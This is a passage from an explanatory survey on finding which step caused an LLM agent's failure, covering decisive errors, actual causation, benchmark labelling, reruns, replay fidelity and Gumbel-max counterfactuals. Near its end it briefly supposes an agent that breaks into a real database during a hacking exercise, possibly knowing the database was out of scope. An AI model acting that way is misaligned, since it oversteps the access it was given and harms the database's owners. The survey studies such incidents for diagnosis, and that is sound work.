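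4. The model, tools and servers worked the same way in all the runs compared, or the log records the differences.
5. The analysis adjusts only for what came before the suspected cause. He and colleagues show that conditioning on later steps or on the outcome makes the result invalid.

A claim about a single failure also requires a narrow range for the probability of necessity. The range is narrowest when failures almost never occur without the cause. Suppose the shop has logged the full context and the probability of each choice for thousands of refund runs with comparable contexts. After weighting, 60% of runs where the agent opened the wrong order ended in a wrong refund, compared with at most 0.1% of runs where it opened the right one. The probability that opening the wrong order was necessary for a given wrong refund is then at least 99.8%. The shop could confidently blame step 3 without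 rerunning the agent.

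## Which step caused this failure, and how well transcript readers find it

The shop could blame step 3 because it had thousands of comparable runs. An investigator with a single failed run usually reads the transcript instead, or has a language model read it, and names the step that went wrong. Researchers call this task "failure attribution". Most benchmarks for it require the reader to identify the decisive error.

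### The decisive error

The decisive error is the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failed run into a success. Let Y_t be the outcome if someone replaced the action at step t with a correct one, left the earlier steps alone and let the agent carry on. The decisive error is then

t* = min { t : Y_t = success }

In the refund run, t* = 3. Correcting the order number at step 4 would also have saved the run, but step 3 came earlier.

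The definition works well when a run contains one error. It gives odd answers in these three invented runs:

- **Trip.** An agent books a flight for the wrong day at step 3 and a hotel in the wrong city at step 6. Either mistake ruins the trip, so no single correction saves the run. It has two obvious errors but no decisive one.
- **Date formats.** Two agents fill in the same spreadsheet, as in the earlier example, and the run fails because their date formats differ. Changing either format would have saved the run. The first agent's choice is the decisive error only because it came first.
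- **Address.** An agent enters the wrong delivery address at step 3. A checker that catches 75% of such mistakes misses this one at step 6. The address is the decisive error, although the system included a checker to repair exactly this kind of mistake.

When no single correction would save a run, as with the trip, *DCFA* (2026) redefines the decisive error as the step whose correction most reduces the failure. This helps only if failure comes in degrees. If the customer would cancel the trip whichever error was corrected, the two corrections tie.

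Benchmarks differ on which step caused the failure in runs like the address one. *AgentRx* (2026) looks for the earliest failure from which the agent does not recover, which is the address. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) attributes the failure to the checker, because the run was still recoverable until the checker failed to do its job. The same answer about the same log could therefore be right on one benchmark and wrong on the other.

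Agents often make errors that they could still repair. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 1,184 failed runs by coding agents. By step 7, half the runs contained their decisive error. By about step 12, half had passed the point after which annotators saw no recovery, and by about step 16, half showed a visible sign of trouble.

### Actual causes and shares of responsibility

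Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a more general account of what it means for one event to have caused another, known as actual causation. In Halpern's 2015 version, an event is an actual cause of an outcome if:

1. Both happened.
2. The outcome would not have happened had the event been different, while some chosen set of other facts (possibly none) stayed as they actually were.
3. No smaller part of the event meets the second condition.

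In the trip run, the two errors together are a cause, but neither is a cause by itself. (Under Halpern and Pearl's 2005 version, each error is a cause, because the analyst may suppose that the other was absent.) In the date-format run, each agent's choice is a cause. In the address run, the wrong address and the missed check are each a cause.

Holding other facts fixed also helps when a backup cause would have produced the same failure. Suppose an agent quotes an outdated price from memory. If it hadn't, it would have called a price tool that returns the same outdated price, so the customer would have received a wrong quote anyway. But the agent never called the tool. With that fact held fixed, the customer would have received a wrong quote only if the agent quoted the price from memory, so quoting from memory is the actual cause.

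This account can return several causes without ranking them. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, offer a way to divide responsibility. Let V(h_t) be the probability that the agent will succeed if it continues from its history h_t after step t. The share of step t is the drop in that probability, divided by the probability at the start:

share of step t = [V(h_{t−1}) − V(h_t)] / V(h_0)

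In a failed run, the shares add up to 100%. Suppose the agent in the address example enters the right address 90% of the time and nothing else can go wrong. Its chance of success is 97.5% at the start, 75% after the wrong address, and 0% after the missed check. The wrong address gets 23% of the responsibility and the missed check gets 77%.

| Run | Decisive error | Actual cause (2015 version) | Largest share |
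|---|---|---|---|
| Trip | None | The two errors together | Flight, 100% |
| Date formats | First agent's choice | Each agent's choice | Second agent's choice, 100% |
| Address | Wrong address | Wrong address and missed check, each | Missed check, 77% |

The shares depend on the order of events. In the trip run, the flight error reduces the chance of success to zero, so the hotel error gets no share. In the date-format run, the chance of success stays at 50% until the second agent chooses. So "Which step caused this failure?" can have several defensible answers even when every fact about the run is known.

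### How far people agree on the labels

All these definitions depend on what would have happened if a step had been different. But most benchmark labels come from people or models that read the finished log and judge what a correction would have done. For Who&When, the benchmark of 184 failed runs on which Ma and colleagues tested CDC-MAS, annotators read each log separately and then discussed their differences. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels and at first disagreed on about 20%.

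A different team, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DoVer*, reviewed 29 of the Who&When labels and considered 14 uncertain, for three reasons that sometimes overlapped:

- In nine runs, the agents had made several separate attempts at the task, each with its own mistakes.
- In five, the fault lay between two agents. In one of these, a supervising agent told a browsing agent to click a control that did not exist, and the browsing agent clicked something unrelated instead of reporting the problem.
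- In seven, the reviewers found no clear error at the labelled step.

GPT-5 agreed with 53% of the labels the reviewers considered certain and 7% of the uncertain ones. For GPT-4o, the figures were 44% and 24%. Poor labels therefore probably explain some of the models' low scores. But the samples are small. The reviewers also noticed the problem by comparing labels with the models' answers, which may have made them quicker to doubt labels the models disagreed with.

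Experts who work independently disagree even more. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) had three experts mark every step that contributed to failure in 289 runs. Of the steps that at least one expert blamed, all three blamed 16.2%, two blamed 27.8% and only one blamed 56.1%. The experts disagreed partly because they had different ideas of how the agents should have approached the task. For example, one might expect a web search where another would accept writing code.

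In and colleagues conclude that benchmarks should accept several answers, ranked by how many experts chose them. That is a fairer test of whether a model reads logs as experts do, but even the top-ranked step may not have helped cause the failure.

People agree more on broader questions. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, annotators judged whether the agent or the task itself was at fault in software engineering runs, and their agreement was 0.93, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Zhao and colleagues report agreement of 0.78 to 0.94 on the labels in their coding study, but their annotators started from a draft by Claude Opus 4.6, which could have led them to the same answers.

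### Scores from 2025 to 2026

In the original Who&When study of 2025, the best method for naming the responsible agent was right in about 54% of failures, averaged over the study's settings. The best method for naming the responsible step was right in about 14%. These figures are now largely outdated. CDC-MAS later named the correct step in 36% of Who&When's short runs, and newer language models have passed that score just by reading the log.

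*CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on the 126 short runs. GPT-5.5 did best, naming the labelled step in 45% of them, compared with 12% for random guessing. In separate tests, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 scored between 45% and 50%.

Long runs are harder. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, report these scores for naming the step:

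| Model | Short runs | Long runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 52% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 51% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 46% | 39% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43% | 29% |

The exact percentages fit test sets of 63 short runs and 28 long ones, so small differences between models mean little.

Readers also do worse when the log is incomplete. Who&When records what each agent wrote but not what it received. Chen and colleagues judge that this makes at least 21% of its failures impossible to attribute reliably. They built TraceElephant, a benchmark of 220 failures with the agents' full inputs, tool records and a description of the system. An AI agent that searched these logs found the right step in 30% of failures, compared with 19% when the inputs were removed and 17% when the system description was removed too. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones would probably score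 higher. Still, the comparison suggests that operators who log full inputs will get better diagnoses.

In *Who&When Pro*, Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) avoided human labeling by causing the failures themselves. They replayed a successful run exactly up to a chosen step, injected one of 17 kinds of error and let the agent continue. This produced 12,326 failed runs, each with the error at a known step. *AgenTracer* also used injected faults, along with replays in which steps were changed, to label runs for training a model.

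Injecting an error into a run gives much better evidence of cause than reading a transcript does, because the original run succeeded without the error. It still doesn't prove that the error was decisive in every case, because the agent makes new random choices after the injection, and some of those runs might have failed without the error. More seriously, injected errors can look different from natural ones.

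### Getting high scores without finding the cause

A benchmark score shows how often a reader matches the labels. Two audits found that very simple programs can match them too.

*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) studied customer-service agents that handle airline bookings and shop orders. In three sets of runs by Llama models, a rule that always picks the last step as the cause was right 67%, 88% and 96% of the time. Most of these agents failed by giving up too early. When no action had made the goal unreachable, the labelling procedure marked the point where the agent gave up, usually at the end.

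Naagarajan and Streif replayed the agents' changes to the database to see how often an action had made the goal unreachable. They found such an action in only 66 of 596 failures, or 11%. In failures of this kind, always naming the last step as the cause did little better than chance.

Language models did worse than the rule, partly because they applied a different definition of "decisive". Mistral Small named the labelled step in 41% of failures in one set. When the researchers' prompt defined the decisive step as the point where the agent gives up, its score rose to 85%. The improvement came from giving the model the labelling convention, and its earlier answers might have been more useful to someone trying to fix the agent.

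Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, found a different shortcut in Who&When Pro. They trained a simple word-counting classifier on the reasoning in individual steps. It saw neither the task nor any other step, so it could not check whether a step contradicted earlier ones. It still found the injected error in all 311 runs of one agent system and in 95% of 3,276 runs of another. GPT-4.1 found the error in only 59% of the first system's runs, even though it read each run in full. The classifier relied heavily on common words such as "already" and "now", which apparently were more frequent in the reasoning at the injected errors.

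In the first system, the agent's written reasoning also stopped right after the injected error, so naming the last step with any reasoning was correct 99.7% of the time. Models that Xu and Gao trained on these labels scored nearly 100%, but their scores fell by 31 to 99 percentage points when the researchers added plausible reasoning to the later steps. The scores of GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, which had no such training, fell by 4 and 9 points.

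These shortcuts are much less useful for natural failures. On another benchmark, AFTraj, a classifier that sees one turn at a time and GPT-4.1 both scored 50.3%, but for different reasons:

| | Injected errors | Natural failures |
|---|---|---|
| One-turn classifier | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 48.1% | 54.5% |

Most of the injected errors came from different kinds of task than the natural ones, which may explain part of this gap. Even so, anyone investigating a real incident should put little weight on a tool's score on injected errors, especially if its developers trained it on such errors.

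### Labels compared with the agent's chances

Shen and colleagues tested transcript readers without human labels. They took 47 failed runs of a coding agent and restarted the agent many times from different points in each run to estimate its chance of success from each point. Four OpenAI models then read the transcripts and named the first mistake in each.

The models gave 188 answers, 26 of which were "no mistake". The agent's chance of success did not fall at 66% of the steps they named. Only 7 answers identified the step with the largest drop, and 43 named a step that came after the chance of success had fallen close to zero. Human judgement was not clearly better. The chance of success also did not fall at 5 of the 10 tested steps that a software engineer named.

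Some of the 66% of answers may have been right about the decisive error, because the measure compares each action with what the agent usually does at that point. Suppose the refund agent opens the wrong record, the laptop order, at step 3 in 95% of attempts. Its chance of success before that step is then at most 5%, so opening the laptop order hardly lowers it, even though correcting that step would make the run succeed. Small drops are also hard to detect, since some estimates rested on only 16 restarts. But the models' answers would be little help to an investigator who wants to know when this agent lost a run it could have won.

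Shen and colleagues also mixed in ten unlabeled successful runs. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra each reported a mistake in eight of them. Some of these mistakes may have been real but harmless. So when a model points to a mistake and explains it, that is weak evidence that the mistake caused a failure.

### Information inside the models

Zheng and colleagues tested whether models contain better information about failures than their answers show. They ran transcripts through seven small open models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and recorded each model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, at the end of every step. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier, to identify the labelled step from these activations.

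| Qwen 7B | Short runs | Long runs |
|---|---|---|
| Best of three ways of asking the model | 14% | 7% |
| Probe | 48% | 29% |
| Asking after "grafting" | 30% | 11% |

Grafting is an intervention on the model. Zheng and colleagues identified components that tend to attend to the failing step and others that help write the answer, then passed the signal from the first group to the second. They conclude that the models contain the information needed for attribution but often fail to express it.

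The probe results are weaker evidence for this than they seem. Like the network in CDC-MAS, the probe may only have learned what kinds of step annotators tend to mark. It scored 37% on short runs even with the smallest model's activations. These models also process text from left to right, so their activations at a step contain no information about later events. The probe can therefore recognise a step that looks like an error, but not whether later events made the error matter. In the address example, the activations at step 3 would be the same whether or not the checker later caught the mistake.

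Grafting is more convincing because it improves the model's own answers, but choosing the components also required labels. Neither method has been shown to help the strongest models, which already match the probes' scores when simply asked.

### What a transcript can prove

A transcript can prove some causal links by itself. The refund log shows that the agent passed the laptop's order number to the refund tool at step 4. If the tool's code always refunds the full price of the order it receives, that number caused the $900 refund. The investigator knows what the tool would have done with the headphone order's number, because ordinary code follows fixed rules.

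The log can't settle the links that pass through the language model. For example, it can't show whether the refused database call led to the wrong choice of record, because no one can work out from the model's code what the model would have done without the refusal. A written explanation such as "I was confused by the error" wouldn't settle this either, because it would only be more text from the same model.

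Transcript reading is still a good way to decide what to test. On short runs, a first guess matches the label about half the time, compared with 12% for random guessing, and that can save an investigator a lot of work. In and colleagues found that combining models from different companies matched the experts' rankings better than asking one model repeatedly. A list of suspected steps is also more useful than a single answer, because Ma and colleagues found that several different corrections could each repair the same failed run. For the refund agent, the list might include both the refused call and the choice of record, and the investigator would then need to test what happens when each one changes.

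## Rerunning the agent with one thing changed

An investigator can test both suspects in the refund run, the refused database call and the choice of record, by rerunning the agent. A rerun works as follows:

1. Restore the situation just before the suspected step, including the agent's context, its software, and the databases and files it uses.
2. Change one thing, such as the database's reply.
3. Let the agent continue by itself until the run ends.
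4. Repeat this many times, because the model makes new random choices each time.
5. Repeat it just as often without the change, and compare the failure rates.

Suppose the shop can do this in a copy of its systems where no real money moves. It might get these results:

| Starting point | Wrong refunds in 100 reruns |
|---|---|
| Step 1, database refuses the call as before | 10 |
| Step 1, database answers the call | 10 |
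| After step 3, laptop record open as before | 95 |
| After step 3, headphone record open instead | 0 |

Opening the wrong record clearly led to the wrong refund. The refusal made no visible difference, although 100 reruns of each kind could miss an effect of up to about eight percentage points. The first row also shows that the agent usually gets this customer's refund right, so the original run was unlucky.

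### What each kind of change can answer

*Causal Agent Replay* defines five changes an investigator can make to a run. Each answers a different question:

| Change | In the refund run | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Draw the action again | Let the model choose a record again at step 3 | Does the agent usually do this here? |
| Replace the action | Open the headphone record at step 3 | Would this other action have saved the run? |
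| Replace a tool's result | Have the database answer at step 1 | Did the result contribute to the failure? |
| Edit the context | Delete the error message before step 3 | Did the message influence later choices? |
| Change the model | Let another model take over at step 3 | Would that model have avoided the failure? |

Resampling an action can give very different results from replacing it. If the agent almost always makes the same mistake, resampling will probably repeat it, so only replacing the action is likely to save the run. Resampling is still the natural way to test whether an action was typical of the agent, and Anthropic used it on real incidents in 2026.

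Pakhomov and Nijkamp distinguish four ways to edit an agent's history: repairing an error, inserting one, attributing the same words to a different source, and substituting neutral text of the same length. In one experiment they cite, a model explicitly corrected a wrong claim from its own reasoning 23 to 93 percentage points more often when researchers attributed the same words to a user, a tool or a memory.

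### Unedited reruns as a placebo

A failed run may succeed on a second attempt with nothing changed. If investigators edit only failed runs and count how many now succeed, even a useless edit will appear to work. They also need placebo reruns, which are restored the same way but keep the original action.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, studied chatbot conversations in which users revealed a task bit by bit. They picked 237 conversations in which the model had done worse than when it received the whole task at once. In each, they replaced one of the model's earlier messages with "Acknowledged", then replayed the user's later messages. The average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.148 higher than in the original conversations.

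At least one such edit helped in 64% of the conversations. But the researchers tried about six edits per conversation, so each conversation had several chances to improve by luck. To isolate the effect of editing, they also compared edited and unedited replays of 40 conversations with one model. The average gain from editing was 0.085. Of 219 edits, 57 improved the result, 35 made it worse and 127 changed nothing. The two results come from different sets of conversations, so comparing them doesn't show how much of the first was due to luck.

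*ReplayRCA* builds a placebo into its score for models that diagnose failures. A model reads the log of a failed run, knowing that it failed, and names one step and one replacement action. The score, called causal repair, is

(1/k) Σⱼ Yⱼ(t, a′) − (1/k) Σⱼ Yⱼ(t, aₜ)

Here t is the chosen step, a′ is the replacement action, and aₜ is the agent's original action. Yⱼ is 1 if rerun j succeeds and 0 if it fails. The benchmark uses k = 5 reruns with the replacement and five with the original action. The diagnosing model cannot send the agent any advice, so it can help only through the replacement action.

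The failures come from a simulated back office where agents handle refunds, product recalls and stock. *ReplayRCA* kept only failures that a rerun was unlikely to avoid by chance. It reran each candidate from the agent's first irreversible action, such as a refund or an email, and discarded the candidate if more than 20% of its reruns succeeded. For the 62 failures that remained, an average of 3.5% of these reruns succeeded.

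Grok 4.7 had the highest score of 13 models. Its replacements raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 40 to 63. Claude Haiku 5.5 had the lowest score, 32.3 points, but reached 47.4 when allowed to reason for longer. None of the 78 differences between pairs of models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so the benchmark doesn't establish a ranking. All 13 models were unable to solve the same five failures.

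As a placebo, *ReplayRCA* restarted runs at randomly chosen steps without changing anything, and 27.7% succeeded. Without this comparison, anyone scoring the diagnosis would have credited it with those successes.

In one of the failed runs, an agent compensated a customer for late deliveries but did not send a satisfactory email. The models disagreed about the remedy:

| Replacement | Successes with replacement | Successes with original action |
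|---|---|---|
| Step 43: send a different email | 5 of 5 (for most models that chose this) | 1 of 5 |
| Step 34: look up a particular order | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Step 42: refund a different amount | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

The replacement at step 42 apparently applied a correction to a refund that was already right. But with only five reruns, chance could explain the difference between three successes and none.

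Finding a change that clearly fixes a run doesn't establish where the failure began. *ReplayRCA* gives the example of an agent that skips the refund policy at step 5 and pays the wrong amount at step 40. Making the agent read the policy could fix the run, and so could correcting the amount. Rerunning the agent shows that both changes work, but an investigator still needs a rule for deciding which step to treat as the origin of the failure.

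### Testing a diagnosis by repairing the run

Ma and colleagues designed their method, DoVer, for teams of agents led by a supervising agent. A language model reads the log, forms a hypothesis about each attempt at the task, and edits the supervisor's plan or instructions at the suspected step. The agents then continue from that step three times. The edited runs succeeded 18% of the time on two harder sets of web-research tasks, 28% on an easier set and 49% on mathematics problems.

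DoVer counts a hypothesis as validated if at least two of the three reruns succeed. If the reruns fail, the hypothesis may be wrong, or the agents may not have carried out the edit. Between 29% and 67% of the tests on the web-research tasks were inconclusive, often because the agents hadn't carried out the edit. In one test, the edit told a browsing agent to jump to the end of an article, but the agent had no tool to do this. The researchers added one, and similar edits then solved the task.

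The DoVer paper compares its method with two that ask for a better answer after the run has ended. Neither of those repaired any of 26 failures. This comparison is a weaker control than restarting from the same step without an edit, so some of DoVer's successes may be due to luck.

*CausalFlow* tries three replacements for each step and treats the step as responsible if any of them turns failure into success. It repaired 555 of 1,299 failures, or 43%. Trying three replacements makes lucky successes more likely. If an agent had a 20% chance of recovering without help, at least one of three useless replacements would appear to work 49% of the time.

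On the two web-research benchmarks, *CausalFlow* also used a language model to predict whether the altered run would succeed, instead of doing a full rerun. A manual check of sampled repairs found that 91% were correct on one benchmark and 86% on the other. The model that wrote the replacements could see the right answer to the task, although its instructions told it not to use the answer directly. On one of these benchmarks, *CausalFlow* repaired 21.9% of failures, and removing the answer lowered the repair rate by 21 points. Many of those repairs may therefore show what an agent could do given the answer, rather than which of its steps went wrong.

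### Why changing an early step also changes later ones

*Causal Agent Replay* draws one step again, lets the agent continue, and measures how often the failure returns. But the agent also makes all its later choices again. Consider an invented agent that greets a customer, opens a record and pays a refund. The greeting doesn't matter, the agent opens the wrong record half the time, and the payment always follows from the record. If a run has failed, redrawing each step gives:

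| First step drawn again | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| Greeting | 50% |
| Choice of record | 50% |
| Payment | 100% |

Resampling the greeting prevents half the failures, but only because the agent then also chooses the record again. *Causal Agent Replay* therefore attributes the failure to the latest step whose effect is statistically clear. Here that step is the choice of record, the last point at which choosing again could prevent the failure.

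This rule doesn't always select the decisive error, the earliest step whose correction would have made the run succeed. In the earlier example of a wrong delivery address, redrawing the checker's decision would make 75% of runs succeed, so the rule selects the missed check instead of the wrong address. The result also depends on the number of reruns. Ten failures in ten reruns are compatible with a 28% chance of success, so with few reruns, the rule may miss the last step that mattered and select an earlier one. If the agent repeats its mistake every time, redrawing may not reveal a cause.

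An investigator can also separate a step's effect from that of later steps by using a placebo, a set of reruns that keep the original action and redraw only what follows. The investigator compares their failure rate with that of reruns that redraw the step too. For the greeting, both rates are 50%, so it had no effect. For the choice of record, the agent fails in 100% of the reruns that keep the original choice and 50% of those that redraw it. Shen and colleagues used this difference, the drop in the agent's chance of success, to divide responsibility.

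### Sharing credit between steps

Some failures need two mistakes. Suppose a wrong refund goes out only if the agent opens the wrong order and also skips a final check. It makes each mistake 30% of the time, independently of the other, and in the failed run it made both. The investigator can keep either mistake, both or neither, and leave the rest to chance:

| Kept from the failed run | Failure rate |
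|---|---|
| Neither mistake | 9% |
| Wrong order | 30% |
| Skipped check | 30% |
| Both mistakes | 100% |

The two mistakes together raise the failure rate by 91 points. Redrawing one step at a time and adding the results would overstate their combined effect. Redrawing the order, which also redraws the later check, lowers the failure rate by 91 points, and redrawing only the check lowers it by 70, for a total of 161.

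*Causal Agent Replay* uses Shapley values to divide the 91 points between the wrong order and the skipped check. Keeping the wrong order adds 21 points if the check is left to chance (9% to 30%) and 70 points if the check is skipped (30% to 100%). Its Shapley value is the average of the two, 45.5 points. The skipped check also gets 45.5 points.

The paper tested its program on an artificial system with this structure. The estimates were 0.44 and 0.45 for the two responsible steps and about zero for a third step that had no influence. A second artificial test, with a single decisive step, also gave the right answer. These tests show that the calculations work when the equations are known and restoration is perfect. The paper doesn't validate the method on real agent failures with known causes.

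Shapley values also require many reruns. Ten steps have 1,024 possible combinations of kept and redrawn steps, and each combination needs several reruns to estimate its failure rate. *Causal Agent Replay* samples the combinations at random, which makes the calculation practical but adds uncertainty.

### Whether the restored run is the same run

All these methods assume that the investigator has restored the original situation. Replay fidelity is how closely a restored run reproduces the original when nothing is changed. It was often poor in Pakhomov and Nijkamp's snapshot test because the snapshots left out the position in the random-number stream.

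Two obvious checks would have missed this problem. Five copies of each snapshot, started with the same seed, always agreed with one another because they all had the same wrong position in the stream. Every continuation reached the same final result because the test program kept retrying tools that failed, whereas a language model might have reacted to a failed call by doing something else. The researchers found the fault by comparing the copies with the live run. They recommend that anyone who reports a rerun also report how often unedited copies match the original. They found no such figure for any of the earlier methods they reviewed.

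In a related check, *ReplayRCA* reruns all the earlier actions before each intervention and confirms that every result is byte-for-byte identical. This is possible because its simulated office always responds to the same action in the same way.

Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, examined AppWorld, a less predictable environment that simulates a phone, a payment service and other apps. They replayed the code from 71 failed runs without a language model, so any differences came from the environment. They first used AppWorld's documented settings, then also reset the random-number generator before every step.

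| What had to match the original | Documented settings | Random numbers reset |
|---|---|---|
| Printed output, database changes and test result | 42 of 71 | 68 of 71 |
| Database changes and test result | 66 of 71 | 70 of 71 |
| Test result | 70 of 71 | 70 of 71 |

Most of the gap in the first row came from the expiry times of login tokens, the codes that prove a user has logged in. These differences hardly affected the final state of the databases. But Liu and Lu ran fixed code, whereas a live agent would read the new text and might react to it.

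Long and complicated runs were the hardest to restore. With the documented settings, all 41 runs with at most one login passed the strictest check, compared with 1 of the 30 runs with more than one. If investigators study only the runs that replay exactly, they may end up with a sample of unusually simple failures.

Even the strictest check missed some differences. In one case, two reconstructions of the same run both passed, and Liu and Lu then ran the same short program in each. In the first reconstruction, every login had produced the same token, so logging out cancelled the token that the program needed next, and it failed to add a playlist. In the second, the tokens were different, and the program added the playlist. An investigator could have mistaken this difference for the effect of an edit.

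Running the agent more times does not correct errors in how its environment was restored. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) notes that averaging reduces random variation but generally can't remove a systematic shift. If the restored order database is never overloaded, 1,000 reruns will all lack the delays of the original day. Comparing edited and unedited reruns still shows what the edit does in the restored system, but the edit may have had a different effect in the original one.

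*Causal Agent Replay* explains that rounding can also make a hosted model's answers vary, even with random sampling turned off. Computers round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the total slightly. The order can depend on how many requests the server handles together. If two words are almost equally likely, that small difference can change which one the model picks and then everything it writes afterwards.

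When Pakhomov and Nijkamp resent identical requests to a hosted model with the same seed, none of the four answers matched the original, but all 34 matched on a server they controlled. Li and colleagues repeated 60 of their most influential edits with random sampling turned off. In 17 cases, the three attempts gave different results for whether the edit helped, harmed or made no difference.

### What would have happened in this very run

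Even if investigators restore the original conditions perfectly, they can't tell what would have happened in the original run if the agent makes new random choices in the rerun. Suppose a confusing product note raises the chance that an agent opens the wrong record from 20% to 40%, and the agent opened the wrong record in a run with the note. If investigators remove the note and rerun the agent many times, it will open the right record in about 80% of reruns, but they still won't know whether removing the note would have prevented the original error.

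Investigators can't tell from that rate whether the agent would have avoided the mistake without the note in this particular run, with the same random draw. Tian and Pearl's formula puts the probability that the note was necessary for the mistake between 50% and 100%, and more reruns would not narrow that range.

To answer the question about the original run, investigators need to keep its randomness fixed. *Gumbel Machine* (2026), which applies the idea to student writing, describes a way to do this called the Gumbel-max trick. For each possible next word, the software adds a random number from a Gumbel distribution to the logarithm of the word's probability, then picks the word with the highest total. Each word is still chosen with its proper probability, but the randomness is now separate from the model's probabilities. The investigator can then change the context, recalculate the probabilities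 and add the same random numbers again.

Treat the choice of record as a single word, and suppose the recorded random numbers were 0.20 for the right record and 0.90 for the wrong one:

| | Right record | Wrong record | Agent opens |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the note | −0.51 + 0.20 = −0.31 | −0.92 + 0.90 = −0.02 | Wrong record |
| Without the note | −0.22 + 0.20 = −0.02 | −1.61 + 0.90 = −0.71 | Right record |

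With these random numbers, whether the agent opened the wrong record depended on the note. If the second random number had been 2.00, the agent would have opened the wrong record with or without the note.

If nobody recorded the random numbers, investigators with access to the model's probabilities can use an algorithm from *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) to infer values that fit what the model wrote. In the example, removing the note would lead to the right record for half of the possible values, so there is a 50% probability that the note was necessary.

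That answer depends on how the software turns random numbers into words. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) explains that the Gumbel-max trick has a property called counterfactual stability, which means the original word stays unless the change raises another word's probability relative to the original's. A different procedure could produce the same probabilities without this property, and the answer could then be anywhere up to 100%. Investigators can't tell from outputs alone which procedure the software used, so they have to know it already or assume one.

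*Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026) extends the method to an agent that acts and then reports what it did. The environment's responses also depend on chance, such as whether a server was slow. An investigator may know exactly how the model chose its words but will usually have to estimate how the environment would have responded to a different action.

Keeping the luck fixed also reduces the number of reruns needed for a comparison. Suppose a correction raises the success rate from 50% to 60% by fixing one run in ten and breaking none. With independent reruns, differences in luck would obscure this gain. If each pair of reruns, one with the correction and one without, shares the same luck, nine pairs in ten have identical outcomes and the rest show the improvement. The investigator then needs about a fifth as many reruns. *Same Luck, Different Choice* (2026) applies the same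 principle to training agents, holding later noise fixed when comparing two actions.

Reusing the original run's random numbers helps less once the two runs diverge. A number that determined which of two records the agent picked in the original run may determine which of two greetings it writes in the rerun, so reusing it no longer keeps anything comparable fixed. *Causal Agent Replay* leaves this method for future work because agents' contexts diverge easily.

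Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026), in *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, measured how quickly a rerun can diverge from the original after one action is changed. They had a small open model browse live websites, removed its first chosen action from the list of options, and let it choose again. At the next step, the model chose the same action in both runs only 28% of the time, and the similarity of the pages it was on had fallen from 1 to 0.52. Changes to the live websites and random choices may have contributed. Whatever the cause, investigators can still compare how such runs end, but comparing them step by step means little.

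### Impossible situations and repeated harm

An edit can put the agent in a situation that no real run could produce. Suppose the shop edits the log to show that the agent refunded the headphones, but the payment system still records a $900 refund for the laptop. If the agent then behaves strangely, the mismatch may be the reason. Pakhomov and Nijkamp recommend deciding first which effect to measure. Editing only the log shows how the agent responds to what it reads while everything else stays the same. To measure the full effect of the mistake, the shop has to restart the run from before the mistake or change the log and the payment record together.

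Conversations have the same problem. Li and colleagues replayed users' original replies even after changing the message the users were replying to. A user's "No, the other one" may make no sense after "Acknowledged". Their results therefore leave out how users would have responded to the changed message.

Computing Shapley values can also require impossible combinations of steps. Suppose the agent opens the headphone order when a step is redrawn. Keeping its original payment would still refund the laptop, which the agent might never do after opening the headphone order.

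Reruns with real tools can repeat the original harm. If the shop restored its agent just before step 4 and let it continue, the agent would probably send another $900. *Causal Agent Replay* excludes tools with real side effects and uses simulated ones in its demonstrations. A simulated tool can return the logged results as long as the agent makes the same calls. When the agent makes a different call, someone has to invent a plausible reply, and the outcome may depend on that reply.

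### The cost of reruns

Investigating one long run thoroughly can take many model calls. Restarting a 66-step run 20 times from every step would take about 44,000 calls if each rerun also ended at step 66. *ReplayRCA* used 39,451 calls to continue runs across its entire study, even though it tested only selected steps and reran the agent five times from each. Its agents were small models, and the paper estimates that larger ones would need 10 to 100 times as much computing power.

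The number of reruns needed depends on the size of the effect. Distinguishing a 90% failure rate from a 10% one takes a handful of reruns with the change and a handful without it. Reliably detecting a difference between 45% and 55% takes about 390 of each.

*Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026) reduces the number of reruns by combining them with predictions. A program predicts the effect of every decision, and the researchers rerun a random sample to measure its errors. If they rerun one decision in ten, each error counts ten times in the correction. The corrected average is unbiased even if the predictions are poor, as long as the program made them before seeing the results. Better predictions reduce the number of reruns needed, but not to zero, because rerun outcomes are random.

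Someone also has to prepare for reruns before the failure happens. Ma and colleagues could not restart the failed runs in Who&When because the published logs contained only the agents' messages. They had to run the tasks again and save the full state at every step. They report that adding this ability to an agent system took a lot of engineering work.

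## Inferring motives: two incident investigations of 2026

Reruns can show which change would have prevented a failure. After a serious incident, people also want to know what the agent was trying to do. An agent that attacks a stranger's server by mistake needs a different remedy from one that recognises the mistake and carries on.

A claim about motive is partly a claim about choices the agent never faced. To apply Ward and colleagues' test, for example, an investigator must work out what the agent would have done if it had been sure of reaching its goal some other way. A log contains only the choices the agent did face, and these usually fit several motives. If an agent breaks into a real database during a hacking exercise, it may have thought the database was part of the exercise, or known that it wasn't and not cared. To tell these apart, an investigator needs further evidence, such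 as the agent's written reasoning, its behaviour in many runs, or experiments that change what it knows.

Investigators tried to establish motives in two sets of incidents in 2026. In one, they had an enormous log but could not run the main model. In the other, the company that owned the models reran them and then abandoned its first explanation.

### Written reasoning as evidence

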